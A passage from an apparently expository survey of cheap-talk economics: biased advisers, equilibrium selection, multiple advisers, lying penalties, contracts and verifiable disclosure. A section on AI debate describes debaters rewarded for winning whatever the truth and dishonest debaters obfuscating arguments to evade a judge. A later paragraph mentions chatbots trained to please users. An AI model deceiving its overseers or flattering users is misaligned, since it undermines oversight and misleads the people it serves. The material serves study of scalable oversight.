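Delegation has an advantage because the decision-maker can choose any action on a scale. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the customer follows every recommendation anyway, so delegating the purchase would change nothing.

### What "closer preferences, more information" means

Crawford and Sobel showed that the decision-maker's expected payoff, assessed before the adviser learns the state, rises as preferences become more similar. This result assumes that the players coordinate on the equilibrium with the most cells and that the regularity condition described earlier holds.

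It therefore compares the best equilibria. Closer preferences make better advice possible but do not guarantee it. For example, an adviser with a bias of 0.04 who babbles leaves the decision-maker with a loss of 0.0833, while one with a bias of 0.12 can reduce the loss to 0.0352.

The claim also holds only on average. With a bias of 0.04, an adviser who sees a state of 0.46 wants an action of 0.50, which is the action taken under babbling. In the four-cell equilibrium, the action is 0.345. A better equilibrium can also fail to distinguish states that a worse one separates. The three-cell equilibrium has a boundary at 0.173, so it separates 0.170 from 0.175, but the four-cell equilibrium puts both in the same cell.

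The regularity condition is harder to interpret because it restricts preferences and probabilities jointly. *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders* (Szalay, 2012) gives separate conditions on each that guarantee exactly one equilibrium for each possible number of cells. With squared losses and a constant bias, it is enough for the state to have a log-concave density (one whose logarithm curves downwards or is straight). The uniform and truncated normal distributions qualify. Under such a distribution, shifting an interval upwards raises the average state within it by no more than the size of the shift.

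### Reasons to expect the best equilibrium

Babbling is an equilibrium however close the preferences are, so predicting that advice improves as they get closer requires a reason to rule babbling out. Both players prefer the most informative equilibrium on average, but this is a weak reason because the adviser speaks only after learning the state and may by then prefer babbling.

The standard criteria for ruling out implausible equilibria restrict what a listener may believe after an unexpected message. They rule out nothing here, because a babbling adviser can send every message at random, so no message is unexpected. A stricter criterion from Joseph Farrell rules out too much, because when the standard example has more than one equilibrium, none of them satisfies it.

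Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, instead proposed the test described in the previous section, under which an adviser in the lowest state must not want to reveal it. Besides the departures from cheap talk mentioned there, they justify the test with an argument about evidence. Suppose the adviser could prove that the state is no higher than it really is. This should hardly matter when the adviser wants to exaggerate upwards. But an adviser in the lowest state would use such a proof to escape any equilibrium that fails the test, while the equilibria that pass would survive.

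Chen and colleagues give the example of a committee that meets behind closed doors and wants the public to think it deliberated for longer than it did. When the committee announces its decision, it proves that it deliberated no longer than the time since the meeting began, but it cannot prove that it deliberated for all of that time.

Another argument is based on where the players would end up if each repeatedly chose the best response to what the other did last. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*. They assume that both sides agree on an ordering of the messages, such as "low", "middle" and "high". The adviser never sends a lower message in a higher state, and the decision-maker never responds to a higher message with a lower action.

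Their example has a bias of 0.05 and three messages. Suppose the adviser starts by saying "middle" in every state. The decision-maker responds to "middle" with the action 0.5. Because of the ordering, it takes an unexpected "low" to mean a state of 0 and an unexpected "high" to mean a state of 1. The adviser's best response is to say "low" below 0.2 and "high" above 0.7. The decision-maker then changes its actions to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.85, and the adviser moves its boundaries to 0.225 and 0.6. After eleven rounds, the boundaries are within 0.01 of those in the three-cell equilibrium, 0.133 and 0.467.

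Gordon and colleagues prove that the process reaches the most informative equilibrium from any starting point if the regularity condition holds and there are enough messages. If there are more messages than cells, the adviser eventually uses only the highest ones, so the language becomes exaggerated even though nobody is deceived.

This argument depends heavily on the shared ordering. Gordon and colleagues show this with a game with two states, two messages and two actions, in which the players want exactly the same thing. Without an ordering, there is an equilibrium in which both players pick randomly between a code and its reverse, and standard refinements do not exclude it. The argument is therefore convincing for players who share words like "good" and "excellent", but less so for players who have to invent a code.

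### A bias that changes direction

So far the adviser has wanted a higher action than the decision-maker does in every state. Some advisers instead have an outward bias, which means they want more extreme decisions, lower in low states and higher in high ones. Others have an inward bias and want more moderate decisions.

*Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011) reports, from Gordon's earlier work, that there is no limit on the number of cells with an outward bias. The extra cells cluster around the state where the players agree, so the advice still isn't exact. With an inward bias, the most precise reports are about extreme states. The vaguest can be about the state where the players agree, because advisers who see more extreme states would also like to report it.

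In Dilmé's approximation, the expected loss depends on the direction of the bias as well as its size. Suppose the bias is zero at 0.5 and its size grows linearly to β at both ends of the scale. The expected loss is about β/18 if the bias is outward and β/9 if it is inward, even though the players disagree by the same amount in each state in both cases.

Reducing an inward bias by the same proportion in every state always improves communication, but reducing it in only some states can make communication worse. In Dilmé's example, a central bank wants investment to stay closer to a long-run target than private investors do. Suppose its bias is proportional to 0.6 − ω, so it overstates low states and understates high ones. If a new governor is half as biased in states above 0.6 and otherwise the same, the approximate loss rises by 4%. This is because the downward bias in high states makes the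 cells shorter again towards the top of the scale, so weakening it leaves those cells longer.

Equilibrium selection also works differently here. Gordon finds that if an inward bias is symmetric around the middle of the scale and the number of cells has a maximum, only the equilibrium with one cell fewer than the maximum is stable, meaning that best responses return to it after a small disturbance.

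### A bias that the listener does not know

Investors often do not know whether a financial analyst wants to inform them or to promote a stock. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, show that any such uncertainty makes full revelation impossible, even when the analyst's interests match the investor's. If investors believed exact reports, an analyst who wanted to promote the stock would exaggerate. Recommendations in broad categories, such as those brokerages use, can instead arise in equilibrium. Under certain conditions, an analyst with aligned interests can credibly report bad news but can never credibly report good news, because an analyst promoting the stock would say the same.

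Disclosing the analyst's interests would solve this problem for the aligned analyst. But disclosure can also reduce the information conveyed, an effect that *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarász, 2008) examines. For example, suppose the adviser's bias is equally likely to be 0.25 upwards or 0.25 downwards. If the decision-maker learns which, the adviser's messages convey no information and the loss is 0.0833.

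If the decision-maker does not know which way the adviser is biased, the messages "low" and "high" can lead to actions of 0.3125 and 0.6875. The upward-biased adviser says "high" in states above 0.25, and the downward-biased one in states above 0.75. These distortions partly cancel, so the loss is only 0.048. With biases of 0.1 in either direction, the same two messages give a loss of 0.026, compared with 0.031 when the direction is disclosed.

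Whether disclosure helps therefore depends on which biases the listener thought possible beforehand. The result also assumes that listeners draw the right conclusions from what they learn, an assumption that experiments with people test.

### An adviser who may know nothing

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a bullshitter, who does not care what is true, is a greater enemy of the truth than a liar. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) examines this claim by adding an uninformed adviser to the standard example. With some probability the adviser knows the state and has the usual upward bias. Otherwise it does not know the state and wants the action to be as high as possible or, in another version, as low as possible. The decision-maker cannot tell which adviser it faces but knows the probabilities and what the uninformed one wants.

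With a bias of 0.2 and an adviser who is always informed, the boundary between "low" and "high" is at 0.1 and the loss is 0.061. If there is a 10% chance that the adviser is uninformed, the boundary falls to 0.095 and the loss rises to 0.064. An uninformed adviser who wants high actions always says "high", so the decision-maker discounts that message, and the informed adviser then uses it in slightly more states.

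An uninformed adviser who wants low actions always says "low". The decision-maker now responds to "low" with an action of 0.24 instead of 0.05, which makes the message more attractive to the informed adviser. The boundary moves up to 0.227, much closer to the middle of the scale. The loss falls to 0.054 because the better boundary reduces it by more than the noise increases it. At a bias of 0.1, where the boundary was already better, the same 10% chance of an uninformed adviser raises the loss from 0.031 to 0.038.

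Frankfurt's claim therefore holds in this model when the uninformed adviser is biased in the same direction as the informed one, but not always when their biases are opposed. Srivastava and colleagues also find that three cells are better than two only if the adviser is likely enough to be informed, so the rule that more cells are better does not always hold.

The timing of advice may help a listener judge whether an adviser knows anything. In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, Smirnov and Starkov (2026) model analysts who know their own competence, care about their reputation and choose when to predict an event. In the equilibria they find, earlier predictions are more credible and more informative than later ones.

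## Several questions and several advisers

An adviser with a bias of 0.25 or more can say nothing useful about a single number. Adding a second number or a second adviser can sometimes make exactly truthful advice possible, however large the bias. This is because bias has a direction as well as a size, and an adviser may have no wish to distort information in other directions.

### Ranking instead of rating

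Suppose the shop sells two laptops, A and B, and the assistant knows how good each would be for the customer. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The assistant wants the customer to think as highly as possible of both. Like any adviser who always wants the highest action, it cannot say anything credible about A alone.

But the assistant can credibly say which laptop is better. On average, the better of two such values is 2/3 and the worse is 1/3. If the assistant says "A is better", the customer estimates A at 2/3 and B at 1/3, and if it says "B is better", the customer does the reverse. The estimates add up to 1 in both cases, so the assistant gains nothing by lying. The customer's expected squared error per laptop falls from 0.083 to 0.056.

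Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, show that rankings are also credible from an adviser with the standard bias *b*, however large, if the bias is the same for every item and the items look alike to the decision-maker beforehand. A ranking only determines which item gets which action from a fixed list. The adviser's loss is the sum of (*a* − ω − *b*)² over the items, and when the squares are expanded, *b* appears only in terms that are the same for every ranking. The rest of the loss is smallest when higher actions go to items with higher states, so the adviser strictly prefers the true ranking.

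With *N* independent items on the uniform scale, a full ranking leaves an expected squared error of 1/(6(*N* + 1)) per item. For five laptops this is 0.028, slightly lower than the 0.031 that an adviser with a bias of 0.1 can achieve by discussing each laptop separately. If the bias is 0.04, ranking does better only with twelve or more laptops. The error goes to zero as the list grows, much as a student's rank in a very large class is a good guide to ability.

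This relies on the items being independent. If every stock's value is the sum of a market-wide part and a stock-specific part, a long ranking reveals the stock-specific parts but not whether the whole market is overpriced. Likewise, the customer can learn which laptop is the best in the shop, but not whether all of them are bad.

The adviser may also prefer a coarser ranking. Suppose a professor ranks three students for an employer who hires anyone with expected ability above 0.6. A full ranking gives estimates of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so only the top student gets a job. If the professor groups the top two together, the estimate for each is 0.625 and both get jobs. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest this may be why some elite schools inflate grades or withhold them from employers.

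### When the adviser has a favorite

Suppose the assistant earns four times as much from a higher opinion of A as from a higher opinion of B. If the customer took "A is better" at face value, the assistant would always say it. In a later paper, *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a credible comparison still exists if the customer knows about the difference. The comparison is credible when the line that separates the two messages is tilted so that both are worth the same to the assistant.

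With these commissions, the assistant says "B" when B's value is above about 0.32 plus 0.36 times A's value, and "A" otherwise. After "B" the customer's estimates are 0.44 for A and 0.74 for B. After "A" they are 0.56 and 0.26. Four times the estimate for A plus the estimate for B is 2.5 in both cases. The advice reduces the customer's expected squared error by 69% for B but only 4% for A, so the customer learns least about the laptop the assistant most wants to sell.

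Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that any adviser whose wishes do not depend on the state can make some informative comparison, however lopsided those wishes are. When such an adviser values the estimates at fixed rates, as here, it can reveal almost everything about *N* items except along the one dimension where it always wants more.

Their result holds only if the adviser's preferences do not depend on the state. For advisers with the standard kind of bias, the earlier paper shows that a ranking of two items generally remains credible when the items differ slightly. According to Chakraborty and Harbaugh's summary, Levy and Razin (2007) found that a large enough bias rules out informative talk altogether if the items differ and are correlated. Adding more independent items helps, because among enough of them some pair will be similar enough to compare.

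### Blurring the message the adviser likes best

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies advisers with state-independent preferences more generally. In the leading example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, each equally likely to be the good one. The think tank's payoff is 2 if the lawmaker adopts reform 2, 1 if the lawmaker adopts reform 1, and 0 if the lawmaker keeps the status quo. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if it is at least 75% likely to be the good one, and at exactly 75% is indifferent between adopting it and keeping the status quo.

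Honest reports are not an equilibrium, because the think tank would always recommend reform 2 if the lawmaker trusted them. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever that is the good one and a third of the time when it is not. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right exactly 75% of the time. If the lawmaker follows that recommendation half the time, it is worth 1 to the think tank, the same as a recommendation of reform 1, which the lawmaker always follows.

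The think tank gains credibility by making its self-serving message less informative. Lipnowski and Ravid show more generally that an adviser can obtain a given payoff, better than it would get by staying silent, whenever some way of releasing information would give it at least that much after every message. In the example, the lawmaker gains nothing from hearing "reform 2", since adopting it is no better than the status quo. The lawmaker benefits only from the recommendation that the think tank likes less.

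They also return to the seller with several products. If the seller wants to make a sale but doesn't care which product it sells, its best cheap-talk strategy is to name its best product. With two laptops and a customer whose alternative is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

### Credible conclusions without credible reasons

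Sometimes a single decision depends on several facts. In *Smooth, strategic communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2014) consider a politician deciding how far to raise taxes and an expert who knows about both sovereign debt and employment. The politician and the expert agree that both facts matter but disagree about how much weight to give each.

Suppose the two facts are independent, normally distributed numbers *x* and *y* with mean zero. The expert's ideal tax change is 2*x* + *y*, and the politician's is *x* + 2*y*. If the politician believed separate reports on *x* and *y*, the expert would distort them. But if the variance of *y* is twice that of *x*, the politician's best guess of *x* + 2*y*, given an honest report of 2*x* + *y*, equals the reported number. The politician can then follow the recommendation exactly, and the expert has no reason to change it. With other variances, the politician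 would want to adjust the recommendation, and the advice would become coarse again.

Deimen and Szalay show that this apparent coincidence arises when the politician picks the best available expert and the expert then chooses what to investigate. The politician should ask for the expert's conclusion without the justification.

### A second opinion on the same question

Suppose two advisers both know ω and both want a higher action than the decision-maker does. The decision-maker hears them separately and follows the lower report. If one adviser is honest, the other can't raise the action by overstating and would only lower it by understating, which neither adviser wants. Honest reporting by both is therefore an equilibrium, however large their biases are.

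Battaglini (1999), in a conference draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, gives two reasons to distrust this solution. If both advisers have a bias of 0.1 and talk beforehand, they can agree to add 0.1 to their reports. The lower report then matches the action they both want, so neither has a reason to break the agreement. The rule also fails if advisers occasionally make mistakes. When one report is 0.40 and the other is 0.60, the decision-maker knows that one adviser is wrong but not which, so it chooses about 0.50. An adviser who sees 0.40 can therefore report 0.60 and get its ideal action.

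The order of speaking matters too. An adviser who hears the first report can go along with an exaggeration that suits both. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, find that full revelation is never an equilibrium when two advisers speak in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting the second never helps. If their biases are opposed, consulting both always helps, and allowing a rebuttal can produce full revelation.

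Two advisers with opposite biases can tell a decision-maker more than either could alone. Suppose one adviser has an upward bias of 0.1, the other has a downward bias of 0.1, and each can say "low" or "high". The upward-biased adviser says "low" only below 0.2, and the downward-biased one says "high" only above 0.8, so the decision-maker learns most when an adviser reports against its bias. The decision-maker chooses 0.1 if both say "low", 0.9 if both say "high" and 0.5 if they disagree. At 0.2 the first adviser wants 0.3, which is halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, so it is indifferent between the two messages. By symmetry, so is the second adviser at 0.8. The expected loss is 0.019, compared with 0.031 for either adviser alone.

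In Battaglini's draft, opposed advisers who report simultaneously can even reveal the exact state if their biases add up to no more than half the length of the scale. But the decision-maker must respond strangely to conflicting reports. With biases of 0.2 in each direction, reports of 0.60 and 0.40 must lead to an action of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, because anything in between would reward one of the possible liars. A decision-maker who allowed for honest mistakes would choose something near 0.5, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

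### Two questions and two advisers

With two questions, the decision-maker no longer needs to punish disagreement. Suppose the customer must choose a processor and a screen, and the right choices are ω₁ and ω₂. A processor maker runs one assistant, which favors a processor *b* more powerful than ω₁ but has no stake in the screen. A screen maker runs the other, which favors a screen *b* larger than ω₂ but has no stake in the processor.

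The customer asks the processor maker's assistant only about the screen, and the screen maker's only about the processor. The first assistant's loss is (*a*₁ − ω₁ − *b*)² + (*a*₂ − ω₂)². Its answer affects only *a*₂, so its best answer is ω₂, however large *b* is. For the same reason, the second assistant reports ω₁ exactly. The two reports can't contradict each other because they are about different things, so an occasional mistake doesn't undermine either assistant's honesty.

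Battaglini (2002) shows that full revelation is possible for nearly any pair of biases, however large the conflict. When an adviser is biased on both questions, the decision-maker has to divide the problem differently. Suppose adviser 1 wants both numbers to be 0.1 too high, while adviser 2 wants only the first to be too high. The decision-maker asks adviser 2 for the total of the two numbers and adviser 1 for the first number, then subtracts to get the second. Adviser 1 can then raise one number only by lowering the other, which gains it nothing. Adviser 2 can change only the second number, on which it has no bias.

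The construction fails only if the two biases lie along the same line, as when both advisers want more of everything in the same proportions. In theory, any difference in direction is enough for it to work, but I would give that little weight in practice, because nearly parallel biases magnify small discrepancies between what the advisers observe. Suppose adviser 1 is biased only on the first question, while adviser 2 is biased on both, with a bias on the second a tenth as large as on the first. If their observations about the first question differ by 0.01, the answer to the second can be off by 0.1.

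### What the construction requires

The decision-maker must know the direction of each adviser's bias, and each adviser must know the answer to the question it gets. The second requirement is a problem because experts usually know most about the matters in which they have a stake. Battaglini's draft opens with the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Supporters of tighter rules talked almost entirely about health and the environment, and opponents about jobs in the car industry. The construction appears to call for the opposite division of labor.

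The advisers must also be unable to enforce a deal. With *b* = 0.1, each assistant in the laptop example loses 0.01 if both are honest. If each overstates its answer by 0.05 as a favor to the other, each loses 0.005. But an assistant that expects this favor can cut its loss to 0.0025 by answering honestly. Battaglini proves that with squared losses no such agreement is self-enforcing. Advisers who can sign contracts or who deal with each other repeatedly might still sustain one.

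Limits on the possible answers cause a different problem. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) considers a fixed budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst, who favors education, reports on military spending, and a right-wing analyst, who favors the military, reports on education. If one of them lies, the two figures can add up to more than the budget. The policymaker then knows that at least one analyst has lied, but not which, and has to respond in a way that rewards neither for lying.

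Ambrus and Takahashi show that such a response exists if the biases are small relative to the range of possible states, but not if they are large and point in sufficiently different directions. They then require the policymaker to respond to two nearly identical reports with an action close to both. With two questions and a range of states that has a smooth boundary, this rules out full revelation whenever the biases point in different directions, even if they are small. Under mild conditions, some information still gets through, even from very biased advisers, unless their biases are exactly opposed.

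Links between the questions matter most when there is only one adviser. Suppose the customer can ask only the processor maker's assistant, and only about the screen. If people who need large screens also tend to need fast processors, a higher answer about screen size also raises the customer's estimate of the processor speed they need, so the assistant exaggerates. Levy and Razin's negative result concerns a single adviser of this kind. A second assistant that reports the needed processor speed exactly removes the problem, because the customer no longer has to infer it from the answer about the screen.

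### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* that two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge, with a reward for the one that convinces the judge. This resembles consulting advisers with opposed biases, except that a debater is rewarded for winning whatever the truth is, while Krishna and Morgan's advisers want an action somewhat above or below the right one, so their wishes depend on the truth.

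Suppose a question has two possible answers, both debaters know the right one, and the judge cannot check what they say. The judge's decision rule assigns each pair of speeches a probability that the first debater wins. Whichever answer is right, the first debater wants this probability to be high and the second wants it to be low, so they play the same zero-sum game in both cases. Such a game has only one value, so in equilibrium the first debater wins as often when it is wrong as when it is right, and the judge would do just as well without listening.

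Debate can therefore help only if it is more than cheap talk. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters narrow their disagreement to a step small enough for the judge to check. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read, though the judge could see which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without a debate, and model judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. Because the quotations were verified, the experiment tested debate with evidence and does not contradict the argument about judges who can check nothing.

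*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared debate with a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. Judges did better with debate on every kind of task. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but otherwise the results were mixed. Both experiments used models that are now more than two years old.

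Equal knowledge is also harder to arrange than the theory suggests. A dishonest debater may build an argument so complicated that an honest opponent cannot find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a protocol in which the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes that the answer is not too sensitive to small errors in the intermediate estimates.

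### Asking several models

A user who asks several chatbots the same question is relying on them to have different biases or make different mistakes. If their developers all trained them to please users or to keep them talking, the chatbots are biased in the same direction, and Krishna and Morgan's result suggests that a second opinion adds little. Assistants from competing sellers are more promising, provided that the user knows what each one sells and asks it about something it doesn't sell.

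Language models can also share mistakes without having any stake in the answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

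Suppose two models each answer 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and an answer they agree on is wrong about 2% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 10% of questions and pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, an answer they agree on is wrong about 8% of the time. Agreement is still better evidence than one model's answer, but a user who assumes the errors are independent underestimates the risk of error by a factor of about four.

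## Penalties, payments and evidence

A decision-maker who has only one adviser and one question can still change what a report costs the adviser or earns it. Suppose first that the customer in the laptop shop takes every figure at face value. If the assistant exaggerates by *d*, its loss is (*d* − *b*)² instead of *b*², so it gains

*b*² − (*d* − *b*)² = 2*bd* − *d*².

The gain is largest at *d* = *b*, where it equals *b*². An expected penalty of at least *b*² for any lie, however small, is therefore enough to make the adviser report the exact truth. With a bias of 0.1, the expected penalty must be at least 0.01. If an inspector checks one recommendation in fifty, the fine for a false one must be at least 0.5. Because the customer is then right to believe the figures, exact truth-telling is also an equilibrium when the customer is fully rational.

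The penalty for lying has to rise with the square of the bias. An assistant with a bias of 0.3 tells the truth only if it expects to lose at least 0.09 by lying, nine times as much as with a bias of 0.1. A regulator who doesn't know the bias has to set the penalty for the largest bias they think plausible.

Many penalties are lighter for smaller lies. If the penalty is *kd*², the assistant minimizes (*d* − *b*)² + *kd*² and exaggerates by

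*d* = *b*/(1 + *k*).

With *b* = 0.1, the assistant exaggerates by 0.05 when *k* = 1 and by 0.01 when *k* = 9. The exaggeration never reaches zero, because a very small lie of size *d* raises the assistant's payoff by about 2*bd* but incurs a penalty of only *kd*². A penalty proportional to the size of the lie removes the incentive to lie altogether if it is at least 2*b* per unit of exaggeration, which is 0.2 here.

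### When the customer discounts the report

A customer who knows that the assistant adds 0.05 will subtract 0.05. In pure cheap talk these adjustments never settle, because an assistant facing a discount of *s* always wants to add *s* + *b*. With the penalty *kd*², it adds only (*b* + *s*)/(1 + *k*). At *k* = 1, a discount of 0.05 leads to an exaggeration of 0.075, a discount of 0.075 leads to 0.0875, and the two settle at 0.1. In general they settle at *b*/*k*. The customer then recovers the exact state, and the assistant incurs a penalty for exaggerating even though it deceives nobody.

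The assistant would be better off if it could stop. But customers expect inflated figures, so an honest figure makes the state look lower than it is. Kartik, whose model of lying costs the first section introduced, works this out for a scale from 0 to 1. At the bottom of the scale, an assistant that sees a state of 0 has nothing to gain from inflating its claim, since the customer will identify the state anyway, and it tells the truth. Above that, each state has to claim enough to set itself apart from the states below. An assistant that claims *m* is exaggerating by

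(*b*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*km*/*b*)).

With *b* = 0.1 and *k* = 1, the assistant claims 0.10 when the state is 0.037 and 0.50 when the state is 0.40. If it reported the true state of 0.40, the customer would infer a state of about 0.30.

The assistant reveals the low states because the penalty deters it from passing them off as higher ones. To make the state seem slightly higher, it has to raise its claim, and the penalty rises faster as the lie grows. Once claims are inflated enough, the extra penalty cancels the gain from a higher action.

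This breaks down near the top because the assistant cannot claim more than 1.00, which it would already have to claim at a state of 0.90. In equilibrium, the assistant claims 1.00 in every state above about 0.86, and the customer responds with the average of those states, 0.93. At 0.86, the assistant is indifferent between claiming 0.96, which leads to an action of 0.86, and incurring a larger penalty to claim 1.00, which leads to an action of 0.93. Its total loss is 0.02 either way.

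The table shows how the outcome changes with *k* when the bias is 0.1.

| *k* | Exaggeration to a customer who believes everything | That customer's loss | States a rational customer learns exactly | The rational customer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | none | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.0064 | below 0.62 | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | below 0.86 | 0.0002 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | below 0.98 | under 0.000001 |

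With no penalty, the credulous customer does better than the rational one, because believing every figure amounts to letting the assistant decide. With a modest penalty, the rational customer does better. The penalty also weakens the case for delegation, which did better than talk in the standard example whenever talk could convey anything. Kartik proves that when *k* is above some finite threshold, talk can do better than delegation whatever the bias, and his numerical calculations give a threshold of 1/4.

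Very small penalties may not make advice any more informative. With a bias of 0.1, the two-cell equilibrium from the standard example survives for *k* up to 0.0075, except that the assistant claims the maximum in every state. The customer learns whether the state is above 0.3 only from the wording, such as whether the assistant calls the top model "perfect" or "absolutely perfect". Larger biases need larger penalties. At a bias of 0.5, where talk without penalties conveys nothing, the messages in Kartik's equilibria become informative only once *k* exceeds 0.25.

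Besides a fine or an aversion to lying, *k* can represent the effort of falsifying figures. The results hold only if the penalty grows with the size of the lie. If an adviser dislikes all lies equally, whatever their size, and dislikes them enough, it has no need to inflate its reports.

### Customers who believe what they hear

Credulous customers can also discipline an adviser, though they are worse off for it. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study an adviser who can lie freely to an audience in which a share α believes every figure and the rest are rational. The scale has no upper limit, so the adviser can always claim a higher figure.

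An adviser who cares about the average response, such as an analyst who wants to move a share price, adds *b*/α to every figure, where *b* is the adviser's bias and α is the share of listeners who are credulous. Rational listeners subtract this amount and learn the exact state. With a bias of 0.1 and 20% of listeners credulous, the adviser exaggerates by 0.5. The credulous listeners' decisions are 0.5 too high and everyone else's are exactly right, so the average response is 0.1 too high, as the adviser wanted.

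The adviser has to mislead each credulous listener more when fewer listeners are credulous. In this example, each credulous listener loses 0.25, which averages 0.05 over the whole audience. If everyone were credulous, the adviser would add only 0.1 and the average loss would be 0.01. Educating some listeners therefore makes those who remain credulous worse off, and can raise the average loss.

When the adviser instead faces one listener who is credulous with probability α, it exaggerates by the same *b*/α but dislikes the result, because the listener always does either less or much more than the adviser wants. The adviser's expected loss is *b*²(1/α − 1), or 0.04 with the same numbers. Exaggerating further would make a credulous listener overshoot by even more, and exaggerating less would lead a rational listener to choose a lower action, so the adviser does neither. This works even if the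 listener isn't credulous, as long as the adviser thinks it might be.

Kartik and colleagues conclude that legally requiring banks to separate research from their investment business would protect credulous investors without affecting those who already discount the reports. In the Crawford and Sobel model, a biased bank conveys less information and gains nothing on average, so it should want to remove the conflict of interest itself. A bank that profits from credulous investors has less reason to do so.

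Besides these fully revealing equilibria, partition equilibria like those of cheap talk can also exist when few listeners are credulous. They depend, however, on somewhat implausible beliefs about unexpected messages.

### Paying for the truth

Fines require someone to establish that a report was false. *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004; journal version 2008) examines whether payments can work without such proof. In the model, the decision-maker commits to a fee for each possible report but stays free to choose any action afterwards. The fee cannot be negative, and it cannot depend on the true state, which a court might be unable to verify even later.

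Such a fee can make the adviser report exactly. If the customer believes every report, overstating by a small amount gains the assistant 2*b* per unit, so the fee has to fall by 2*b* per unit as the reported state rises. The cheapest schedule that does this is

fee = 2*b*(1 − ω).

With a bias of 0.1, the customer pays the assistant 0.2 for recommending the cheapest laptop, 0.12 for one at 0.40 and nothing for the most expensive. The assistant loses part of its fee if it exaggerates, and honest reporting is its best choice in every state.

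But the average fee is *b*, here 0.1, which is more than the loss that learning the truth would remove. That loss is 0.031 if the customer relies on free advice and 0.083 if the customer ignores the assistant. The fee exceeds the benefit at every bias in the standard example. When the bias is small, the customer would pay *b* to remove a loss of about *b*/3.

Krishna and Morgan prove that full alignment is never optimal for the decision-maker under much more general payoffs. The fee for any report must be high enough to keep the adviser from sending a higher report and collecting that fee instead. Paying for honesty near the top of the scale therefore raises what the decision-maker must pay for every lower report.

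If the customer stops paying for exact reports above 0.9 and accepts the message "above 0.9" for free, the expected squared error rises by less than 0.0001. The fee at 0.9 can then fall from 0.02 to 0.0075, because claiming "above 0.9" is less attractive than claiming an exact high state for a fee. The fee for every state below 0.9 falls by the same 0.0125. The expected saving is about 0.012, well over a hundred times the increase in expected squared error.

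The best contract in the standard example pays only for reports of the lowest states, which never cover more than a quarter of the scale, and leaves the rest to cheap talk. At a bias of 0.1, the customer pays for exact reports below 0.2, with fees that fall from 0.05 to 0.01. Above 0.2, the assistant says for free whether the state is below or above 0.4. The customer's total loss, including fees, is 0.025, compared with 0.031 without a contract.

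The improvement is modest, and the customer's loss under delegation would be only 0.01. Krishna and Morgan find that their contract does better than full delegation only when the bias exceeds 0.244. Contracts improve most on unpaid advice at intermediate biases, because there is little left to gain when preferences are close, and the information costs too much to buy when the bias is 1/2 or more.

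### Statements the adviser can withhold but not falsify

Some claims come with proof. Suppose the seller of a used laptop knows its quality, a number from 0 to 1, and has a test report that the buyer can authenticate. The seller wants the buyer to think as highly of the laptop as possible. The seller can show or withhold the report but cannot alter it.

A buyer who treats silence as uninformative estimates the quality at 0.5. Every seller with a better laptop then shows the report. Silence now means the quality is below 0.5, so the buyer lowers the estimate to 0.25, and sellers with laptops between 0.25 and 0.5 show their reports too. This repeats until only the seller of the worst possible laptop has no reason to show the report. Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and Sanford Grossman's article on warranties from the same year introduced the argument.

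It also works for an adviser with the standard bias *b*, even if *b* is small. If the state is higher than the action the customer takes after silence, that action is too low for both of them, so the adviser would rather prove the state. The adviser therefore stays silent only in states at or below that action. The average of those states is lower than the action, so the customer has to keep revising downwards until silence implies a state of 0.

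Vague statements hide the state no better than silence does. If the assistant truthfully says "at least 0.4", the customer can assume that the state is exactly 0.4, since an assistant that could prove more would have done so. A skeptical listener can therefore learn the exact state from an adviser that refuses to lie but is willing to be vague, even if the adviser does not care whether the listener's beliefs are accurate.

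Cheap talk cannot do this because an adviser can send any message in any state. When proof is required, an adviser who sees 0.60 cannot show that the state is 0.95. But proof helps only if it limits exaggeration in the direction of the adviser's bias. An upward-biased adviser who can prove only that the state is no higher than some value is in almost the same position as one with no proof.

Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, gives one set of conditions under which everything comes out:

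- the adviser can prove any true statement about the state
- the adviser's preferences over actions are the same in every state and always run in one direction, such as upwards
- the decision-maker gains less from each further increase in the action.

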